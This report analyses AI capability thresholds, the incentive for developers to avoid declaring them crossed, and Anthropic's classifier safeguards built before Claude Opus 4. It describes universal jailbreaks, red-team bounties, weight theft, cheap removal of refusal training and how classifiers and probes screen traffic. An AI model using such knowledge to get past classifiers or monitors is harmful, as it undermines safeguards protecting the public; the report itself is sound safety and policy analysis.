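# Building AI safeguards before a capability threshold requires them

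## Capability thresholds and the safeguards they require

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in an AI model at which the developer has promised to have stronger safeguards in place. A common example is the ability to help a beginner make a biological weapon. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable models, publish policies with such thresholds, as do some of their competitors.

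If a developer has promised safeguards for models above a capability threshold, and a new model crosses it before they are ready, the developer must hold the model back, spend heavily in a hurry, or break its promise. It therefore has a reason to keep the model below the threshold, or at least to conclude that the model is below it. Building the safeguards before any model needs them might reduce this avoidance incentive, since crossing the threshold should cause less delay and expense once the safeguards exist and are cheap to run.

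### If-then commitments

A capability threshold is part of an if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped the nonprofit METR develop the idea in 2023, described the general form in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace: if an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or further development if necessary to ensure they are.

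His worked example of an if-then commitment concerns a model that can walk a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction. The novice has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep relevant expertise. The model has the capability if its advice would give that person a substantial chance (he suggests more than 10 percent) of producing and releasing a weapon that does catastrophic damage. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that would reliably keep a determined person from getting such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain a copy. A developer that cannot do this should not deploy the model or even keep it.

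Part of the idea's appeal was political, since someone who expects such a model next year and someone who never expects one can accept the same commitment. The sceptic expects to have to do little beyond some testing. Early preparation was also part of the idea from the start, and part of its appeal. A company that forecasts when its models will reach the capability can work backwards to the date by which it needs the protections. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic as saying that several of its teams had to increase hiring sharply to have a reasonable chance of being ready.

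### From one proposal to twelve frameworks

The public case came in September 2023 with METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities and then went by the name ARC Evals, wanted each developer to write down five things:

- the observations that would make it unsafe to continue
- the protections it needs to contain the risk
- the tests that would catch early warning signs
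- its response if a model passed the limits and the protections could not catch up, including a pause
- the means by which others could check that it was keeping its word

Anthropic published the first version of its policy on 19 September 2023, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). METR, which had already been consulting with several parties, published a week later. Anthropic organised its policy around "AI Safety Levels", loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous organisms. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed late the same year. In that early version, OpenAI rated models low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk, and could deploy a model only if the score after mitigations was medium or lower. Google DeepMind's 2024 Frontier Safety Framework had "Critical Capability Levels" but let the company choose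 the safeguards for each level case by case.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of this type, and four more joined later. The number of companies with a framework more than doubled during 2025, according to MLex's *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (2025). In December of that year, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The count was still twelve in September 2026, when Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026) collected every public version of their frameworks. Four large developers, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, had no full framework when Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies in July.

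METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve documents, and conditions for halting development in eight. The thresholds also leave a good deal to the judgement of the developers' own staff, who decide what counts as significant or meaningful help. In the versions that METR compared, Anthropic's lower threshold for weapons of mass destruction was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use them. OpenAI's was "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, measured against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's was uplift to "low to medium resourced actors" that adds expected harm at severe scale.

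### Deployment safeguards and the protection of model weights

Karnofsky's example requires two kinds of protection, and eleven of the twelve frameworks contain both. Deployment safeguards stop people who have access to a model from getting dangerous help from it. A developer can train the model to refuse, run classifiers (separate models that screen requests and answers and block a defined kind of harmful content), monitor use, vet users, or try to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model. The developer tests these measures by having a "red team" try to break them. In 2024 red teams generally succeeded. According to Karnofsky, users could get around refusal training on nearly any task with the right pattern of dialogue.

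Weight security protects a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it up. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own machines without most of the deployment safeguards. Classifiers, monitoring and vetting are outside the model, on the developer's servers, so a thief avoids them. Refusal training is in the weights, but a thief can undo it with a little further training, and Karnofsky cites researchers who did so cheaply with open models from Meta. Keeping knowledge out of the model in the first place gives some protection even after a theft, because the thief would have to add it. Publishing the weights has the same effect as losing them, which is why Karnofsky considers a commitment not to release a model openly once it has the capability in his example.

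Theft is also hard to repair because a developer cannot recall a stolen copy of the weights, whereas it can fix a classifier that lets harmful content through within days. Good security also consists of many separate practices, and a failure in any one can undermine the rest. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both looked for a standard in guidelines from the research organisation RAND, which set out how much protection weights need against different types of attacker.

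Under METR's 2023 proposal, a lack of deployment safeguards blocks a product launch, while inadequate security can stop a company's research. A developer that cannot prevent misuse must not deploy the model, even internally. One that cannot secure the weights must lock them down as well as it can and avoid building further models with such capabilities until its security improves. OpenAI's current framework makes a related distinction between its two thresholds. At "High", the lower one, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases a model and suitable security while it develops one. At "Critical", it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

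### Ways of staying below a threshold

A developer that expects its next model to land near a threshold before its safeguards are ready has four ways to avoid the safeguard requirement. It can train or release a weaker model, test less thoroughly, interpret ambiguous results as below the threshold, or rewrite the threshold. Only a weaker model avoids the capability itself. The other three options change what the developer has on record about the model without making it less dangerous.

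A developer without the required safeguards might settle for a weaker model by stopping training early, keeping certain material out of the training data, or selling a smaller version. If the capability really is dangerous, the commitment is then working as intended, and Karnofsky lists the removal of dangerous knowledge among the deployment safeguards. But weakening the model can also remove useful abilities. METR expected bioweapons ability to arrive alongside very beneficial abilities, such as medical research, and Karnofsky notes that stripping the relevant data could damage a model's general grasp of chemistry and biology. Releasing a weaker version also doesn't protect the stronger one from theft if the developer keeps it on its own servers.

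Thorough testing costs much more than thin testing because it takes skilled people and time. A model that fails a test may pass once the tester prompts it differently, trains it a little further or gives it tools. A developer that would rather not know what its model can do can stop early. METR found a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities in only seven of the twelve frameworks. Sincere testers miss things too. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), testers must be better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities, and the tests of the time were extremely likely to overlook some of them. An outsider who sees only a result of "below threshold" cannot easily tell whether the tester made little effort or made an honest effort and missed something.

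Ambiguous results are inherent in capability testing. Nobody can run the test that would settle the question in Karnofsky's example, which is to give novices the model and some equipment and see whether they produce and release a weapon. Developers mostly use quick substitutes, such as questions in biology and chemistry, and they deliberately make these easier than the real task. A model that does badly is then probably below the threshold, but a model that does well may or may not be above it. As models improve, more of them do well on the easy tests, and more decisions depend on someone's judgment of mixed evidence. A developer can guard against its own optimism with a buffer, introducing the safeguards when tests suggest that the capability is near. Some have leaned toward caution in practice, despite the incentive to avoid finding that a threshold has been crossed. In 2025 several developers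 announced that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out a crossed threshold, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

A developer can also change a threshold after setting it. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research once described progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The later text drops the number and refers to "historical rates", while the company said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its levels. Zhu found the change by comparing successive versions of seven developers' frameworks. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent) weakened or removed a commitment or moved it to another document. In their own accounts, the developers failed to identify 64 percent of all material changes on a strict reading and 30 percent on a lenient one.

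I would not lean too hard on those figures as evidence of avoidance.

Language models did much of the coding, with Zhu as the only human judge. Only 69 of the material changes concerned thresholds and triggers, and Zhu draws no conclusion about intent. A company may drop a number because it turned out to measure the wrong thing. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) had already observed that outsiders cannot distinguish adaptation from weakening without a changelog.

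A developer's policy can't trigger safeguards for a capability if it sets no threshold for that capability. In April 2026, OpenAI classed its model GPT-5.5 as High for cybersecurity, added safeguards and opened a "Trusted Access" programme. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from the same month, completed a simulated network attack in six of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that Mythos nevertheless triggered no protocol under Anthropic's policy, because the policy had no cyber threshold. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos anyway, but it did so at its own discretion, which if-then commitments are supposed to replace.

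### Voluntary policies and the first laws

Most of these policies are voluntary. Anthropic, for example, calls its policy "our voluntary framework" in the April 2026 version. The same company typically sets the threshold, runs and interprets the tests, and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Several frameworks provide for outside audits or a role for the board. But the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that had seven outside experts do its grading, found that even the more complete ones sometimes lack truly independent audits and clear decision authority. It urged OpenAI, for instance, to end its leadership's power to override its internal Safety Advisory Group.

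The same experts criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or voiding pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. METR had already proposed a similar exception in 2023. It said a developer might keep scaling if others' progress posed unacceptable risks, provided the developer told its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe. METR also never meant voluntary policies to replace regulation.

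California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, and New York and Illinois will do so from the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The EU's Code of Practice places a similar duty on the companies that sign it. California's law requires a developer to comply with its own framework, but the developer chooses the thresholds in that framework.

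## How ready safeguards lower the cost of crossing a threshold

A developer that finds its model over a capability threshold faces three kinds of cost. While the model waits for safeguards that are not ready, the developer loses sales and ground to competitors, which is the delay cost. Developing and testing the safeguards is a one-off expense, the build cost. After that comes the running cost, which lasts as long as the developer offers the model: computing power for the classifiers, salaries for the people who review alerts, and customers who leave because a filter keeps blocking harmless questions. If C is the total cost of crossing, then

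C = delay cost + build cost + running cost

A developer that built its safeguards in advance doesn't have to wait for them when a model crosses the threshold. It also can't recover the money it spent building them by concluding that the model is harmless, so that money is a sunk cost and no longer counts for or against crossing. The cost of running the safeguards still counts, because the developer pays it only if it switches them on.

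The argument for building early then goes as follows:

1. Tests of a model near a threshold usually leave room for doubt, and the developer decides how to read them.
2. The more it costs to find the model over the threshold, the stronger the evidence the developer will want before it does so.
3. Building the safeguards early cuts that cost to the running cost alone.
4. If the running cost is small, the developer will accept weaker evidence. It also has less reason to test thinly, weaken the model or rewrite the threshold.

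Anthropic staff have described pressure of the kind in step 2 on their own company's risk assessments.

METR wrote in 2023 that a responsible scaling policy should keep a developer's protective measures ahead of its models' dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky, in his primer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, hoped for a "race to the top" in which developers compete on the strength of their safeguards, because they could not release powerful models without them. The further claim that a developer with its safeguards in place will be readier to admit what its model can do is this report's inference from those points and some basic economics.

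### A worked example

Every figure in this example is illustrative. A developer has finished a model, and the test results are ambiguous. Let q be the developer's own estimate of the probability that the model is over the threshold. If it declares the model over, it pays C. If it says nothing and the model is in fact over, it suffers a loss H, which might include fines, lawsuits, a damaged reputation and its share of any disaster. Saying nothing therefore has an expected cost of q × H. Declaring is cheaper when C is less than that, or in other words when

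q > C/H

Suppose that H is $4 billion. The safeguards take ten weeks and $100 million to build, each week of delay costs $200 million, and running the safeguards over the model's life costs another $100 million. For an unprepared developer, C, the cost of declaring that the model has crossed the threshold, is $2.2 billion, so it declares only if it thinks the model is more than 55 percent likely to be over. A developer that has already built the safeguards faces only the $100 million running cost, so it declares at any probability above 2.5 percent. If both look at the same model and put q, the probability that it is over the threshold, at 30 percent, the unprepared developer treats the model as safe and the prepared one switches the safeguards on. Anthropic did something similar to the prepared developer in May 2025, when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards for a model that it had not shown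 to be over the threshold.

Most of the difference comes from the delay. In this example, each week of waiting raises the bar for declaring by five percentage points. A developer that has paid for its safeguards but needs two more weeks to install them would declare above 12.5 percent, so even partial readiness helps a good deal.

Similar arithmetic applies to the decision whether to test at all. A developer that never ran a thorough test may face a smaller loss because it can plead ignorance. Suppose it loses only $1 billion if an untested model turns out to have been over the threshold, and q is 20 percent. An unprepared developer that skips the test expects to lose $200 million. If it runs a perfect test, it has a 20 percent chance of learning that it must pay $2.2 billion, an expected cost of $440 million, so it is better off not testing. A prepared developer that skips the test would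 switch the safeguards on for $100 million. If it tests, it has a 20 percent chance of having to pay that $100 million, an expected cost of $20 million. It will therefore want the test as long as the test costs less than $80 million.

The developer has to decide whether to build early before it knows whether the model will cross the threshold. Let p be the chance that the model crosses, and assume the developer will comply if it does. Building early costs $100 million, plus another $100 million in running costs if the model crosses. Waiting costs $2.2 billion if the model crosses and nothing otherwise. The expected costs are equal when 100 + 100p = 2,200p, which gives a p of just under 5 percent. If the developer thinks the chance is higher than that, building early has the lower expected cost.

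These results depend on H, the cost to the developer of being over the threshold without declaring it. If H is only $1 billion, the unprepared developer never declares, since its C is more than twice that, while the prepared one declares when the probability of being over is above 10 percent. If H is under $100 million, neither ever declares. Building safeguards early lowers the cost of admitting that a model is dangerous, but a developer that neither fears discovery nor cares about the harm itself still has no reason to pay for even cheap safeguards.

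### When the safeguards are expensive or impossible

Now suppose that the safeguards cost $3 billion to run, perhaps because they drive away many paying customers, and that everything else stays the same. For the unprepared developer, C is $5.1 billion. That is more than H, so it would not declare even if it were certain that the model was over the threshold. The prepared developer faces a cost of $3 billion and declares if it is more than 75 percent sure. Building early helps somewhat, but a prepared developer that is 70 percent sure its model is dangerous still has a reason to call it safe.

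The running cost doesn't change the decision to build early for a developer that is sure to comply, because the developer pays it either way if the model crosses the threshold. The break-even chance of crossing is still about 5 percent. But in this example, a developer that will comply only when it pays to do so must expect q to end up above 77.5 percent to gain from building early, compared with 5 percent when the safeguards are cheap to run. Making safeguards cheaper to run is therefore as much a part of preparation as building them. Cutting the running cost from $3 billion to $1 billion would lower the prepared developer's bar from 75 to 25 percent.

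Some required safeguards may not be available however much a developer spends. METR gave the example of an AI system that could cause human extinction, or that could automate AI research and so speed the arrival of such a system. It thought adequate protection might require major advances in the basic science of AI safety and information security, which could take a long and unpredictable time. In that case, a policy might commit the developer to an indefinite pause.

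In the worked example, a 19-week wait is enough to bring C up to the full $4 billion. If the wait were any longer, the developer would not declare a model it knew was over the threshold. The delay cost eventually stops growing because the model goes out of date, but losing a year of earnings at $200 million a week would cost $10.4 billion, more than two and a half times H. The developer can't remove this cost by building the safeguard early, since it doesn't know how to build it. It can pay for research, but the safeguard still might not be ready in time. The avoidance incentive is therefore strongest for the capabilities that METR thought would need the most extreme protection.

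| Safeguards | Cost of crossing if unprepared | Unprepared developer declares when | Cost of crossing if prepared | Prepared developer declares when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap to run ($100 million) | $2.2 billion | q is above 55% | $100 million | q is above 2.5% |
| Expensive to run ($3 billion) | $5.1 billion | never | $3 billion | q is above 75% |
| Nobody can build them yet | up to the model's whole value | never | preparation is not possible | no such case |

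### French firms and the 50-employee rules

Too few AI developers have thresholds to measure how strongly developers avoid crossing them. Economists have measured similar behaviour among French firms, whose legal duties increased at 50 employees. At that size a firm had to set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of its payroll, form a health and safety committee, and report its labour contracts to the government every month. Dismissing ten or more people at once also became more expensive.

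In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied how French firms reacted. They used tax records from 1995 to 2007, covering about 2.2 million firms a year, and concentrated on the roughly 200,000 in manufacturing. In most countries the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases, following a power law. In France the curve breaks at 50 employees. Too many firms have 49 employees and too few have slightly over 50, and after that the curve resumes at a lower level. They built a model in which better managers run larger firms and every firm above 49 employees pays extra, then looked for the extra costs that best reproduced the broken curve.

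They found that the duties acted like a 2.3 percent tax on labour, though the estimate ranged from 0.7 to 5.9 percent when they varied their assumption about how quickly the gains from adding workers tail off. The avoidance is easier to see, since 12 percent of firms with 49 employees stayed at exactly that number for two years running, compared with 4 percent of those with 47. Productivity was unusually high just below the line, which suggests that some firms there would otherwise have grown. These firms also expanded in other ways, as hours per worker rose from about 1,650 to 1,710 a year and investment per worker jumped.

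Some firms could have avoided the rules on paper by hiding workers or splitting into two companies, but Garicano and colleagues doubted that this explained much. Hours and investment, which firms had no reason to misreport, also changed near the threshold, and the French state had 2,190 inspectors in 2009. The break also appears among firms that belong to no larger group.

For the argument about safeguards, it matters whether the firms were avoiding a one-off cost or a continuing one. Gourio and Roys (2014) tried to separate the two in *Size-dependent regulations, firm size distribution, and reallocation*. Pooling the years 1994 to 2000, they counted 9,916 firms with 49 employees and 4,140 with 50, a ratio of 2.40. Among firms that had exceeded 55 employees at some earlier date, and so had presumably dealt with the rules once, the ratio was 1.47. The ratio of firms with 47 to 49 employees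 to firms with 50 to 52 was 2.57 overall and 1.13 in this group.

Gourio and Roys concluded that firms faced a one-off cost of about one year's average wage, plus a continuing payroll tax of only 0.04 percent. They thought the one-off cost was mainly the time a manager spends learning the rules and working out how to comply. A continuing cost alone would not explain why some firms have exactly 50 employees, since no firm should choose 50 when it could have 49. In their model, firms of exactly 50 paid the one-off cost when they were larger and have since shrunk.

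This is the closest evidence to what happens once a developer has paid to build its safeguards. Firms that had crossed the threshold before were much less likely to stop short of it. A smaller excess of firms remained at 49, which is what a modest running cost would produce.

Garicano and colleagues, however, disputed the one-off reading, because in their data firms that had been at 50 or more within the past five years still tended to get stuck at 49. Gourio and Roys suspected that an earlier version of Garicano and colleagues' study had overestimated the continuing cost by fitting the whole range of firm sizes, including very small and very large firms that depart from the power law for other reasons. The drop from 2.40 to 1.47 comes from counts of firms and doesn't depend on either model, but it has other possible explanations. Firms that once grew past 55 may have been the ones that minded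 the rules least. Gourio and Roys also point out that a works council may be hard to dissolve, in which case a firm that shrinks below 50 keeps paying for it and gains little by staying there.

The French results make it plausible that organisations, including AI developers, will hold back at a sharp line even when crossing it costs fairly little, and that they will hold back less once they have paid the one-off part of the cost. The results provide no evidence about the delay cost, which was the largest item in the worked example, because a French firm's new duties follow its fiftieth hire and don't delay it.

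The French firms also had to actually stay small, because an inspector can count employees. A developer whose model is near a threshold can stay below it by interpreting its own tests leniently, without losing sales, so avoidance should be more common than in France. But a developer that really holds back a model may lose its place in the market, whereas a French firm that stops at 49 employees gives up the output of a few workers. Competition therefore discourages developers from training weaker models but makes a lenient interpretation of the tests more attractive.

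### Objections

If ready safeguards make a threshold easier to cross, developers may cross it sooner and more often. The safeguards remove the reason some developers would otherwise have to train a weaker model or keep a strong one off the market. Anyone who wants dangerous capabilities to arrive later, or not at all, will see this as a drawback.

The effect on risk depends on what developers would do without ready safeguards. Suppose a share h of them would hold the model back, and the rest would release it unprotected without declaring that it had crossed the threshold. If ready safeguards lead all of them to release the model with protection, the total risk falls only if the safeguards remove more than a share h of the risk from each release. For instance, if half the developers would have held back, the safeguards must remove more than half the risk. If all the developers would instead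 have avoided the threshold by testing thinly or rewriting it, h is zero and any working safeguard is an improvement. I think this kind of avoidance is more common, since developers lose less by it than by giving up a good model, but nobody has measured it.

That calculation covers only the danger the threshold was set for. Releasing a model earlier may also bring forward other dangers that its safeguards don't address. METR accepted this trade-off in its bioweapons example, where a developer that could prevent misuse and theft could continue deploying the model. Its staff disagreed about pausing AI development, however, and METR later edited its proposal after readers worried that it seemed to offer conditional pauses as a substitute for an immediate one.

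A second worry is that a developer might stay unprepared on purpose, since the developer with the avoidance incentive also decides whether to prepare. It could put off the work and then argue, when a model crosses the threshold, that a long delay would be unreasonable and the rule should be relaxed. In the first version of the worked example, waiting costs a developer that complies an extra $2 billion if the model crosses, so the strategy makes sense only for a developer that expects to be let off.

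The argument for building early doesn't resolve this on its own, so the excuse has to become harder to use. METR's proposed exception for developers facing reckless competitors would help. To use it, a developer would first have to exhaust other ways of dealing with the competition, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and would have to admit that its scaling was unsafe. A policy or a law could also require developers to start work on safeguards before a model reaches the threshold, so that being unprepared is itself a breach. Outsiders would find a missed deadline much easier to spot than a generous reading of a test.

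A developer could also make itself "ready" by defining the required safeguards as whatever it already has. C would then fall to almost nothing, and the developer could declare every model over the threshold without protecting anyone. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework left room for this because it let the company choose safeguards case by case, although the company said it intended to match specific safeguards to capability levels in a later version.

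The best protection against this is to set the requirement before the model exists and to state it as a result the safeguards must achieve. The example commitment in Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer does so. Under it, a red team would certify the safeguards only if its own attempts to get weapons advice from the model failed. A developer can't meet that standard by listing the tools it already has.

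But developers may not yet know enough to write firm requirements. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended commitments that are vague, preliminary and open to revision. He argued that the realistic alternative was to delay risk management until the science matured, which could take decades. He wanted companies to develop their commitments the way they develop products, by releasing an early version and improving it. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

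His argument is reasonable, but it makes this objection harder to answer, since a developer that is free to revise its requirements as it learns can also revise them to suit itself. Karnofsky suggested that critics look at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions they list. But a company that lowered its requirements every six months could do well on the first measure. The timing of revisions would be more useful to check. If a company loosens a requirement just as a model approaches the threshold, it should have to explain why.

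Finally, safeguards built early may not fit the model that arrives. The model may pose a different danger than the developer expected, or users may get around a filter in ways its designers never considered. In the worked example, suppose that the developer must start again and bear the full delay if the early safeguards don't fit. The break-even chance of crossing, which is about 5 percent if the safeguards are certain to fit, must then be divided by the chance that they fit. It rises to about 10 percent if that chance is one in two, and to about 24 percent if it is one in five.

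Uncertainty can also be a reason to wait. In Gourio and Roys's model, a firm that is unsure of its future puts off the one-off cost for longer than it would if it knew it would stay large, because it might shrink again and have wasted the money. Waiting makes sense for a firm that can comply quickly once it decides to grow, but it makes less sense for a developer that needs ten weeks or more to get ready and loses $200 million a week in the meantime.

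Karnofsky replied in the Carnegie Endowment primer that many different dangers call for the same protections, such as strong security for model weights, and that these would probably help against dangers nobody has thought of yet. This is truer of some safeguards than others. Weight security is useful whatever the model can do, and it takes a long time to put in place. A classifier trained to recognise questions about biological weapons doesn't help against a model that is good at hacking, though the monitoring systems and staff around it may. A developer unsure what its next model will be able to do can therefore start with weight security and monitoring, and leave some of the work on classifiers until it has a model to test them on.

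## Anthropic's misuse safeguards, built before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic started work on its classifiers long before it had a model that clearly needed them. It switched them on in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4, although it had not shown that Opus 4 was over the capability threshold. It has since cut the computing they require to a small fraction of the original amount.

### From the 2023 policy to the release of Opus 4

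In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy promising stronger protections, called ASL-3, for models that could substantially help people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. At the time, almost anyone could find a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards on most questions in a field. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company had committed itself to the hard technical problem of making such jailbreaks difficult to find. Anthropic worried more about universal jailbreaks than isolated safeguard failures because a novice building a weapon would probably need dozens of answers over weeks or months.

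Anthropic began paying outsiders to attack its new safeguards in August 2024, nine months before it activated them. Its *Model safety bug bounty* invited researchers to apply to test its next-generation system. According to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), no technology company then had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. The first results came out in January 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described a prototype that had withstood thousands of hours of attacks, and a version that needed less computation and that Anthropic could plausibly use in its products.

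Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 the next month under its ordinary ASL-2 protections because it judged the model to be far enough below the threshold. But Sonnet 3.7 had done somewhat better than earlier models on tests that stand in for the steps of making a biological weapon, and Anthropic expected later models to come near the threshold or cross it. After the release, it decided to give its next top model the ASL-3 protections whether or not it had established by then that the model needed them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company wanted to be able to apply the protections before its policy might require them, and it wanted to begin early because it expected to have to revise them repeatedly.

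Anthropic then tested its updated classifiers on Sonnet 3.7. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced rewards of up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of the classifiers. The test was open only to people Anthropic invited, and it ended on 18 May. Four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new programme on Opus 4. A developer can test classifiers before the dangerous model is ready because they are separate from the model they guard, and their strength largely determines how well the whole system holds up.

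Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on several weapons-related tests, including tasks about acquiring a virus. Some outside testers told Anthropic that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tried. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that Opus 4 had advised novices on producing biological weapons more effectively than earlier models. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule this out.

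Anthropic's policy required the higher protections for any model that the company had not shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold, so it activated them for Claude Opus 4. They included deployment safeguards and stronger protection for model weights. Anthropic kept open the option of removing them if further tests showed that Opus 4 fell short of the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, stayed under ASL-2.

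### How the classifiers are made

Anthropic begins with a written set of rules called a constitution. The rules sort uses of the model into prohibited uses, uses that could be legitimate but bear on the danger in question, and clearly fine uses. In the chemical weapons example that Sharma and colleagues published, a user may ask for an explanation of high-school chemistry or a list of common medications, but not for help acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals.

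A language model without refusal training then writes questions that cover all the categories, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. To add variety, Anthropic translates and rewords the examples, disguises some of them with known jailbreaks, and has a model devise new attacks. It also adds many harmless questions and answers so the classifiers learn not to flag harmless content. Sharma and colleagues got this harmless data from outside contractors and didn't use customers' conversations.

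Finally, Anthropic trains language models on these examples to act as screens. In the 2025 design there were two. The input classifier reads the user's request. The output classifier reads the answer while the main model is writing it, and after every token (a word or part of a word) it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a set level, the answer stops there. The user sees the text as it appears and doesn't have to wait for a check at the end. Training minimises the following quantity:

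loss = λ × (error in predicting the next token) + sum over all positions of (error in predicting whether the whole text is harmful)

The sum trains the classifier to recognise a harmful answer as early as possible. The other term, weighted by λ, maintains the classifier's general language ability, which stabilises training.

Lowering the level at which the classifier stops an answer blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues looked for the settings that caught the most attacks while keeping wrong refusals under set limits, such as no more than half a percentage point of extra refusals on one collection of real multi-turn conversations. A refusal rate therefore means little without the share of attacks that the same system stops.

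The written rules also help address the concern that early safeguards may not fit the model that arrives, because Anthropic can cover a different danger by rewriting the rules, generating new examples and training again. The prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the version that used less computing power covered chemical weapons. The classifiers that Anthropic activated with Opus 4 initially covered only biological weapons. Anthropic had therefore used the method with several sets of rules before it needed any of them.

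### Monitoring, repair and exemptions

The classifiers have to work instantly and cheaply, so they miss some things. Anthropic therefore runs slower, more accurate classifiers over past conversations, within privacy and data retention limits. These can't stop an answer, but they can show that someone has got past the real-time classifiers. The company also pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for a reported universal jailbreak. If a good one takes a skilled person about 50 hours, the top reward comes to $520 an hour. Contractors watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys.

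When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it has a language model write many variations of it and trains the classifier on them. Anthropic tested this method on about 16,000 prompts from its earlier red teaming, divided by date. After it trained the classifier on variations of the earlier half, the success rate of attacks in the later half fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it another hour or two, though deploying it could take days. If an attack exposed a basic flaw in the design, fixing the flaw might take weeks or months.

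These repairs also made the classifier wrongly block more graduate-level biology questions in the same test, with the share rising from 17.9 to 21.5 percent. Anthropic expected that more examples of harmless advanced biology would lower it again. Organisations whose legitimate work the classifiers obstruct can apply for an exemption. Anthropic checks by hand that the organisation is genuine, has followed the usage policy and has adequate security, and it continues to monitor the exempted use.

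Anthropic expected that, even with these safeguards, an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on 10–20% of days or fewer. This forecast was based partly on tests of older classifiers.

The policy required Anthropic to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. In its safeguards report, Anthropic interpreted this as a duty to put significant obstacles in the way of the most likely routes to a weapon. It rejected stricter readings, which would have required it to block unlikely routes too or achieve perfect protection, partly because the burden would be out of proportion to the benefit. Anthropic published this interpretation in the same report in which it argued that its safeguards were good enough, which comes close to a developer defining the required safeguards as whatever it already has. The policy limited that freedom by listing seven criteria,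 among them red teaming to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently, but Anthropic itself decided what "highly unlikely" meant and whether it had met that standard.

### What the classifiers cost to run

The prototype was robust but unusable because it refused about 44 percent of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic had invited 405 people to attack it, of whom about 183 took an active part, and paid out $95,000. Sharma and colleagues estimated that participants spent about 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One participant seemed to have done so, but the cause was a programming error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an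 answer. Because the test came early, Anthropic learned of the error months before the safeguards had to protect a model in public use.

For the version that needed less compute, Sharma and colleagues built the classifiers from a smaller model, added many more examples of harmless content and adjusted the blocking levels. With a set of rules about chemical weapons, these classifiers increased compute use by 23.7 percent and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. In automated tests, the protected model blocked 95 percent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent for the same model without classifiers. Part of the drop in refusals from the prototype came from the narrower rules. Under the prototype's broader rules, the improved classifiers refused about 1.74 percent of traffic, which is a fairer comparison with the prototype's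 44 percent.

When Anthropic activated the safeguards in May 2025, it described the extra computing as "moderate". A much cheaper design followed in January 2026. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, who all work at Anthropic, made three changes:

- a single "exchange" classifier reads each answer together with the question that produced it, which makes disguised content easier to recognise
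- a cheap screen checks everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive classifier
- in the final system, the cheap screen is a "probe", a simple calculation on the numbers that the main model has already produced inside itself while writing

The probe saves the most computation. For one mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a larger classifier. The decision on that traffic is based on a weighted average of the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

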